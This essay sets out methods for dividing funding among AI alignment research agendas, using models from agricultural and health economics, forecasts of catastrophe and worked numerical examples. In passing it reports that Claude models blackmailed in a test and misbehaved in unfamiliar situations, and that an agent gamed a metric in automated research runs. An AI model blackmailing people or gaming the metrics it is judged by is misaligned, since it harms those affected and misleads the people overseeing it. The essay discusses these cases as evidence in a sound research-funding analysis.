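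Counting how many developers adopt a method can mislead funders, because developers also make mistakes. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A funder counting adoptions in 2025 would have recorded the training method as a success.

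Adoption is still worth recording, since a technique can't make AI systems safer if no developer uses it. But agricultural economists multiply adoption by the cost saving on each farm that adopts, and alignment funders have no comparable figure for the benefit to each developer. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools in its products, but that they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. If funders only counted adopters, they would rate these monitors as highly as ones that caught everything, and would give no credit to theory that developers may not be able to use for years.

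Papers and citations measure research activity at an even earlier stage. Citations can show that other researchers found a result useful, but a whole field can be too optimistic about a technique. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. Researchers kept improving technical measures such as approximation error, but the team couldn't tell how useful a smaller error was.

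The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from these features would work better than others in unfamiliar situations, but they mostly did not. The tools did help discover unexpected things inside models, but the team still cut back its work on them because it thought their usefulness did not justify the field's investment. A funder guided by the number of papers would probably have spent more.

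AI has also made papers easy to produce, so any funder that rewarded the number of papers would soon receive a great many. Chen and colleagues, for example, had their agents write a short paper with an abstract and at least five references for each of the 1,601 methods they proposed.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Economists could estimate the expected loss from pandemics by fitting a curve to data on centuries of epidemics. But the probability of an AI catastrophe has to come from people's judgment, and their judgments differ widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters," people with excellent records on short-term questions, spent months debating such risks. The table shows their median forecasts for 2100.

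| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The debate barely narrowed the gap. AI researchers' opinions also vary greatly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. The median respondent put the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

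Waiting will do little to settle the disagreement. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts after an extinction, and ten years without one would give almost no reason to prefer either forecast. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, a 3% forecast implies a 99.6% chance of ten years without extinction, and a 0.38% forecast implies a 99.95% chance.

Researchers can check the same people's shorter-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported in 2025 that superforecasters had on average put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this doesn't show that they underestimated the danger, which also depends on how well alignment and other safeguards work.

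Even an accurate forecast of extinction risk would mainly help funders choose between AI safety and other causes. To choose between interpretability and alignment theory, a funder has to know how much the next dollar spent on each would change that risk. If $10 million lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, the effect would be far too small to detect in a survey whose two groups gave estimates more than two and a half points apart.

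### Should funders favor work they can measure?

Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers easily fool themselves, and that they notice a failed idea sooner when they test it on an objective task. Their best evidence is the contrast between slow progress on sparse autoencoders and the quick correction of Sonnet 4.5's misleading test result. They recommend looking for some sign of success within about two weeks, then making a deliberate decision about whether to continue. Lindsey's team has also moved toward work that may improve safety within 6 to 18 months. But according to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey uses objective tasks mostly to check a finding at the end and is wary of using them to guide the research.

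Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on the DeepMind proposal, objects that this way of choosing projects steers people away from major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and Ngo thinks they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. He believes much of the AI safety field has stopped trying to solve alignment, although he directs his sharpest criticism at work other than DeepMind's.

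Alignment research also offers reasons to fund unmeasured work, beyond the example of famous scientists. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. If Hubinger is right, a funder who pays for reductions in today's misbehavior will soon find little left to reduce, while the most dangerous problems go unfunded. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, since their agents work by improving benchmark scores and some failures have no benchmark.

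Neither side has measured the returns to its approach. Newton and Darwin are successes chosen in hindsight, like hybrid corn, and nobody has counted the researchers who followed their curiosity and found nothing. The DeepMind evidence is one team's account of its own work, mostly on one technique.

The disagreement depends largely on whether good ideas show early signs of success. Suppose a team works 52 weeks a year, each idea takes 26 weeks to finish, and one idea in ten succeeds.

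| Check after two weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Rejects every bad idea and no good ones | 1.2 |
| Rejects every bad idea and half of the good ones | 0.8 |
| Rejects every idea | 0 |

Even a check that throws away half of the good ideas quadruples the team's output, because it saves so much time on the bad ones. But the same check will eliminate any kind of theory that never produces visible results in its first two weeks. Nanda and colleagues allow more time in areas where results take longer to appear. They also agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and concede that basic science may produce more of the largest breakthroughs. But they think the marginal researcher should move toward measurable work, because too many already prefer basic science.

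That judgment is from late 2025, and AI agents have since made measurable work much cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent, compared with $150 for each human researcher. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers closed 97% of a measured performance gap for about $18,000. AI companies have their own reasons to pay for measurable work, so an outside funder's money may add little to what would be done anyway.

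People who can tell whether a measure is still valid may now be scarcer. The nonprofit Arcadia Impact examined its own automated research in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In one run, a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. In another, the agents immediately reached the maximum score, so the metric could no longer distinguish a good method from a better one.

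## How would an alignment portfolio be worked out with these methods?

Agricultural economists estimate a program's return by multiplying a few separate quantities, such as a crop's value, the chance that the research succeeds and the share of farmers who will adopt the result. A funder could estimate the return on an alignment agenda in the same way:

Return to the next dollar = harm at stake × share of it the agenda addresses × rise in the chance of success × chance developers adopt the result × counterfactual share × chance it arrives in time

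Each term has a counterpart in agriculture or health, but the evidence for alignment is weaker.

| Term | Counterpart | What could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake | Disease burden, expected loss from pandemics | Forecasts of catastrophe |
| Share the agenda addresses | Share of a crop's losses due to one pest | Experts' views on which failures are likeliest, investigations of incidents |
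| Rise in the chance of success | Scientists' forecasts of breeding results | Past spending, guesses at the total cost of a solution |
| Adoption | Spread of new varieties among farmers | What the method costs developers, their record with earlier safeguards |
| Counterfactual share | Division of credit for crop varieties | Other funders' plans, what became of rejected applicants |
| Arrival in time | Research lags and discounting | Forecasts of AI progress, the agenda's pace so far |

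The next table applies the formula to three imaginary research agendas, using invented numbers. Agenda A is work on improving the monitors for AI systems in use, B is research into how models work internally, and C is alignment theory.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share the agenda addresses | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Rise in the chance of success from the next $10 million | 2.1 points | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
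| Chance developers adopt the result | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Counterfactual share | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Chance it arrives in time | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points | 0.0166 | 0.0082 | 0.0028 |

The returns are in a ratio of about 6 to 3 to 1. C addresses the most harm and depends most on this funder, but it ranks last because its results would probably arrive too late and developers might not use them.

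The chance of catastrophe is the most disputed number in the table, but changing it would change all three returns by the same proportion. It matters more when a funder compares alignment with other causes, though a higher risk does not always strengthen the case for alignment. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction in every century and survived this one, it would survive nine more on average. At 50%, it would survive only one more, so there would be less future to save.

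The counterfactual share has to account for people as well as money. *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* warns that analysts often overlook what a charity's employees would otherwise have done. If a grantee hires a researcher who would otherwise have done 70% as much good at another safety organization, the counterfactual share is at most 30%, even if no other funder would have made the grant.

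### Estimating the chance of success

Alignment researchers, unlike plant breeders, have no record of similar finished projects by which to judge a new one, and they may not know the cost of a solution to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems of this kind in a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He imagines a problem that stays entirely unsolved until total spending reaches some unknown amount, and is then solved completely. If nobody knows the rough size of that amount, he suggests spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold range of cost is equally likely.

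If x is the lowest plausible cost and y is the highest, the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches z is:

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose that, before any money is spent, we expect a solution to cost between $10 million and $10 billion, with a one-in-three chance that $100 million is enough and a two-in-three chance that $1 billion is enough. Raising the total budget from $100 million to $110 million adds 1.4 percentage points to the chance of having enough, but adding the same $10 million to a $1 billion budget adds only 0.14 points.

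If $100 million has already been spent without solving the problem, a funder should use a higher figure, because the remaining probability is spread over a narrower range, from $100 million to $10 billion. The next $10 million then adds ln(1.1)/ln(100), or 2.1 points, which is the figure in the table. If the problem is still unsolved after $1 billion, the next $10 million adds 0.43 points.

The highest plausible cost is largely a guess, but errors in it have a limited effect on the estimated return. The marginal return is proportional to 1/ln(y/z), where y is the highest plausible cost and z is now past spending. If one analyst thinks a solution could cost up to ten times what funders have already spent, and another thinks it could cost up to 10,000 times as much, their estimates of the return differ only by a factor of four. Doubt about whether a solution exists has a much larger effect,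 because the whole estimate is multiplied by the probability that one does. An agenda with a 10% chance of being solvable has a tenth of the expected return it would have if it were certain to be solvable.

Cotton-Barratt applied a version of the formula to nuclear fusion. He guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there was a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. These guesses gave an expected benefit of $22 for each extra dollar, which he thought was high enough to justify a more careful calculation.

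The formula fails when researchers know things it doesn't account for. If any solution will need $500 million of routine testing, the first $100 million cannot produce one, however easy the rest turns out to be. Continued failure may also mean either that the problem is hard, as the formula assumes, or that researchers have been pursuing a bad idea. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) finds that when someone cannot tell which is true, the best search alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. A funder should therefore be slow to give up on an agenda because its first approach failed.

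Many agendas consist of separate problems, some easy and some hard. Cotton-Barratt argues that their combined returns will also be roughly logarithmic if the difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and no single discovery dwarfs the rest. He tested this on 100 imaginary problems, each 5% harder than the last, which researchers attacked in parallel. Under a logarithmic curve, doubling total spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units would reduce the marginal return by a factor of 2. It fell by a factor of only 1.4 with 100 problems, and by 1.9 with 200, which covered a wider range of difficulty.

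Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, instead model the chance that advanced AI goes well as an S-shaped function of how prepared its developers and safety researchers are. The first and last dollars achieve little, while the middle ones achieve a lot. They start from $4 billion of capital and also try other amounts.

| Increase in starting capital | Rise in the model's measure of success |
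|---|---|
| $40 million to $400 million | 5 points |
| $400 million to $4 billion | 22 points |
| $4 billion to $40 billion | 35 points |

A logarithmic curve would give the same rise in every row. If the S-shaped curve is right, a small funder may do better by backing one agenda heavily, or saving until it can, than by giving a little to each. Cook and Corlouer chose most of their inputs by judgment and encourage readers to substitute their own, so their results don't show which curve is correct.

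Evidence on scientists' output fits strongly diminishing returns, at least for individual researchers. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* studied highly successful researchers at one top American institution. When a researcher's total funding doubled, the number of papers rose by about 26% and their quality fell by about 7%. If benefit is the number of papers multiplied by their quality, it is proportional to spending to the power of 0.22. The best budget shares are then close to those for a logarithmic curve. For example, weights of 6, 3 and 1 would give shares of 66%, 27% and 7%, compared with 60%, 30% and 10% for the logarithmic curve. But papers are a weak proxy for solved problems, and a whole agenda may have a different curve from one laboratory.

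### Deadlines and research lags

An alignment method may be worthless if it arrives after developers have deployed the systems it was meant to make safe, whereas a better crop variety is still useful if it arrives ten years late. A simple model of this deadline assumes a constant hazard, h, the yearly rate at which the deadline arrives if it has not arrived yet. A result with a lag of L years is then in time with probability e^(−hL). At a 15% hazard, a result keeps 74% of its expected value with a two-year lag and 22% with a ten-year lag.

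Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has shown a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, which is close to the median that a 15% hazard implies. Other forecasts imply much lower rates. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if that happens, a 25% chance that it would be by 2039. The table shows how much value survives if these events are the deadline.

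| Forecast | Approximate yearly hazard | 2-year lag | 6.1-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 15% | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Ord | 4.5% | 91% | 76% | 64% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 1.7% | 97% | 90% | 84% |

The panel's figure may be too low for this purpose, because dangerous systems could exist before most experts agree on what to call them.

The middle lag comes from agriculture, where Rao and colleagues found across 2,418 evaluations that benefits began on average 6.1 years after research started. At a 15% hazard, an alignment agenda with the same lag would lose 60% of the value of its benefits. Some alignment work is much faster, such as the half-hour tests that Chen and colleagues' AI agents ran on small models.

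A funder who is unsure of the hazard should average the value an agenda keeps under each possible hazard, rather than use the average hazard. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. An agenda with a ten-year lag keeps 61% of its value in the first case and 8% in the second, for an average of 34%. Using the average hazard of 15% would give only 22%. For a two-year lag, the figures are close, at 76% and 74%. Accounting for uncertainty about the hazard therefore raises the estimated value of slow agendas more than that of fast ones. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

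Timelines forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. FutureSearch (2026) reports that most forecasters it followed moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. If Kokotajlo's milestone were the deadline, his change would cut the value of a ten-year agenda from about 15% to about 4% of what it would be without a deadline. A funder who followed every update would repeatedly start and stop long projects, which is expensive.

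When other people's spending is growing fast, early money matters most if the deadline is near. In an earlier essay, Ord credits this argument to Cotton-Barratt. If everyone's combined spending on an agenda grows by 30% a year, compounded continuously, it will be 1.8 times today's level after two years and 20 times after ten. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar spent now therefore does 11 times as much good if the deadline is two years away than if it is ten. Averaged over all possible deadlines at a 15% hazard, that dollar does a third as much good as it would if nobody else spent anything more, and the counterfactual share should include this factor of one third.

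### If AI does the research

AI can shorten lags by doing some of the research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, gives several estimates of how much AI speeds up work at AI companies. For coding, Kokotajlo's median estimate is a factor of two. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of four, though the forecasters suspect that is too high. Another researcher estimates a factor of 1.7 for all AI research labor.

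Faster research helps slow agendas most. Suppose theory takes eight years of research and two more years for developers to adopt the result. If AI makes the research four times as fast, the total lag falls from ten years to four, and the chance of arriving in time rises from 22% to 55%. For an agenda with one year of research and one of adoption, the same speedup raises the chance only from 74% to 83%.

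The same AI systems may also bring the deadline closer. The chance of arriving in time depends on the hazard multiplied by the lag, so an agenda gains only if its lag shrinks by a larger factor than the hazard grows. If the hazard doubles to 30%, the theory agenda's chance is 30%, still higher than before. If the hazard quadruples to 60%, its chance falls to 9%, because adoption still takes two years.

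AI will probably not speed up every agenda equally. It can work fastest on problems where a computer can check each attempt, such as reducing misbehavior on a benchmark or proving a precisely stated theorem. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes early tests in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' judgment about which research to pursue, on tasks with checkable answers. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that the effect of AI on AI research largely depends on whether progress comes from many small improvements or from rare creative ideas. A funder could ask which kind of progress each alignment agenda depends on, and ask its researchers to estimate the lag twice, once assuming today's AI tools and once assuming much better ones.

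The prospect of better tools is also a reason to wait. Ord thought specific research could be worth less than a tenth as much if done too early, because researchers might choose the wrong problem or lack tools that would make the work easy. But he was writing when a survey of experts put the median date for human-level AI at 2040. The deadline could now be a few years away, which makes waiting riskier. Waiting makes most sense for work that AI will soon do much more cheaply.

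### Dividing $100 million

With logarithmic returns, the parity rule applies, so each agenda's share of total spending should equal its share of the total weight. An agenda's weight is the product of the terms other than past spending. If three agendas have weights of 6, 3 and 1, total spending of $100 million should be split into $60 million, $30 million and $10 million.

That split applies to all spending on the agendas, past and new. A funder should add past spending to the new budget, divide the total according to the weights, and give each agenda the difference between its share and what it has already received. An agenda that already has more than its share gets nothing, and the others split the new money. The table shows the result in millions of dollars for different amounts of past spending, if the weights stay the same.

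| Past spending on A, B and C | New money for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Very little | 60, 30, 10 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 300, 20, 5 | 0, 74, 26 |

In the second row, A's marginal return starts at twice B's and doesn't fall to B's level until A has received the whole $100 million, so a funder who gave each agenda its share of the new money would waste some of it on B and C. In the third row, the agenda with the highest weight gets nothing because other funders have already paid for its best work.

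The weights are also uncertain, and value of information (VOI) methods from health economics can show how much it is worth to improve them. Suppose little has been spent in the past and C's weight is either 0.1, with probability 0.9, or 10, with probability 0.1. C might be a theory that is probably useless but would matter most if it worked. Its expected weight is 1.09, so a funder deciding now would split the money almost as before. The benefit in the table is 6 · ln(a) + 3 · ln(b) + w · ln(c), where a, b and c are the three budgets in millions of dollars and w is C's true weight.

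| | C's weight is 0.1 | C's weight is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Budgets chosen without knowing | 59.5, 29.7, 10.8 | 59.5, 29.7, 10.8 |
| Benefit | 34.927 | 58.487 |
| Budgets chosen after learning | 65.9, 33.0, 1.1 | 31.6, 15.8, 52.6 |
| Benefit | 35.628 | 68.626 |
| Gain from learning | 0.701 | 10.139 |

The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.701 + 0.1 × 10.139, or 1.645. A larger budget could produce the same gain without the funder learning anything. Multiplying the budget by m adds 10.09 · ln(m) to the expected benefit, because 10.09 is the expected sum of the weights. This increase equals 1.645 when m = e^(0.163), or 1.177. Learning C's weight before dividing the money is therefore worth as much as a 17.7% larger budget, and the funder should be willing to spend up to $15 million of its $100 million to learn it.

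Most of the gain comes from the unlikely case, in which the funder would raise C's budget from $10.8 million to $52.6 million. If the board would never put half its money into such an unusual agenda, the study is worth much less. An unreliable study is also worth much less. One that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever weight is true, would be worth as much as a 5.1% increase in the budget, or at most $4.8 million.

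Information about deadlines can also be valuable. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) considers a funder who is almost certain that AI will take a moderately long time to arrive, then becomes almost certain that it will arrive soon. Changing its spending plan to match raises the funder's expected success by 40%. A funder who makes the opposite correction gains 20%. These gains come from correcting a confident mistake, so a funder who already hedges would gain less.

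### Correcting for noisy estimates

The highest estimates are probably too high, so a funder should shrink each estimate toward the value of a typical agenda, and shrink less reliable estimates more.

Analysts can do this on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten. Suppose the true values of agendas have a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale and the errors in the estimates have one of 1, with both following bell curves. The fraction of an estimate's distance from the median that survives is:

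0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

An agenda whose estimate is 100 times the median is two units above it on a log10 scale. Shrinkage reduces this to 0.4 units, and 10^0.4 is about 2.5, so the funder should treat the agenda as about 2.5 times as good as the median one. The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes of error.

| Standard deviation of errors | Estimate of 100 times the median shrinks to |
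|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 1.3 times |

The estimate can easily have a typical error of 1 on the log10 scale, which is a factor of 10. This happens if five of the terms multiplied together are each typically wrong by a factor of 2.8 and their errors are independent.

Shrinkage can change a budget drastically. Suppose a funder has $100 million for two agendas, one estimated at 100 times the other. Based on the raw estimates, the funder would give them $99 million and $1 million. If the true ratio is 2.5, the right split is about $72 million and $28 million, and using the raw estimates does as much damage as losing half the budget.

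To estimate the size of the errors, a funder could have several people evaluate the same agendas independently. The spread of their answers shows how much individual judgment varies, but not any mistakes they all share. The spread of true values is harder to estimate because nobody has observed it for any set of alignment agendas. If a few agendas are hundreds of times better than the rest, as the best agricultural projects were, assuming that true values follow a bell curve will shrink their estimates too much. The VOI calculation suggests that paying for a closer look at an agenda with a high estimate, before committing most of the budget, is better than simply trusting the estimate.

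### Agendas that need each other

The estimate so far adds up each agenda's benefits separately, but one agenda may be a substitute for another, or useless without it. Suppose agenda D has a 50% chance of success and agenda E has a 10% chance, and that $10 million would raise either chance by 1.4 percentage points. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.

| | Gain from funding D | Gain from funding E |
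|---|---|---|
| Either success is enough to prevent the harm | 1.26 points | 0.7 points |
| Both must succeed | 0.14 points | 0.7 points |

If either success is enough, the money should go to D, because E's success would often be redundant. If both are needed, the money does five times as much good in E as in D, because D's success would usually be wasted for lack of E's. Both would be needed if, for example, E were a way to detect deception in AI systems and D were a training method that works only if someone can detect deception.

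Cook and Corlouer found a similar effect when they divided spending between research and influence over AI developers. If research could fully replace influence, the best plan put nearly all the money into research, which was cheaper. Otherwise, the funder had to spend quickly on influence, which was scarce.

Agendas may also fail for the same reason. *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion, 2025) found that drug companies increasingly pursue the same biological targets, so their projects tend to succeed or fail together. If two substitute agendas each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% if they are independent, but only 30%, the same as for one agenda alone, if both depend on the same assumption. A funder should therefore ask what would make each agenda fail, and be willing to fund one with a lower estimated chance of success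 if it could still succeed when the others fail.

### Work that speeds up AI

Some alignment research also helps developers build more capable AI. For instance, a method that makes models follow instructions better makes them more useful as well as safer. If such research brings the deadline forward, every other agenda has less time to succeed.

A funder can subtract this harm from the benefit in the same units. Suppose each extra year before the deadline lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, another invented figure. Agenda A's next $10 million lowers the chance by 0.0166 points, so it does net harm if it brings the deadline forward by more than about six days. C's next $10 million has a much smaller direct benefit, so it does net harm if it brings the deadline forward by more than one day. Nobody has measured such effects for real grants, but a funder can ask whether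 a side effect of this size is plausible and reject the grants for which it clearly is.

Funders may disagree about whether speeding up AI is harmful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people whose existence doesn't depend on the choice, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though he often favors a brief pause before full deployment. A funder who shares that view might count the six days as a benefit, while one who cares mainly about future generations would count them as a loss. Better evidence about the grant would not settle that disagreement.

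### When funders disagree

Even funders who agree about capabilities may give the agendas different weights. Suppose two funders have $50 million each. The first weights A, B and C at 6, 3 and 1, and the second weights them at 1, 3 and 6. The table shows the total each agenda receives, in millions of dollars, under two approaches.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each funder follows its own weights and ignores the other | 35 | 30 | 35 |
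| Each funder fills the gaps it sees after the other's grants | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Both funders consider the result of filling gaps worse, by about as much as losing 3% of the combined budget, even though this method takes account of what others have already paid for. Each cuts its grant to B because the other is also paying for it, and uses the money for an agenda that the other values little. As a result, B, which both value moderately, ends up with a third less. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance how much each will give to B, or by pooling their money and dividing it according to the average of their weights.
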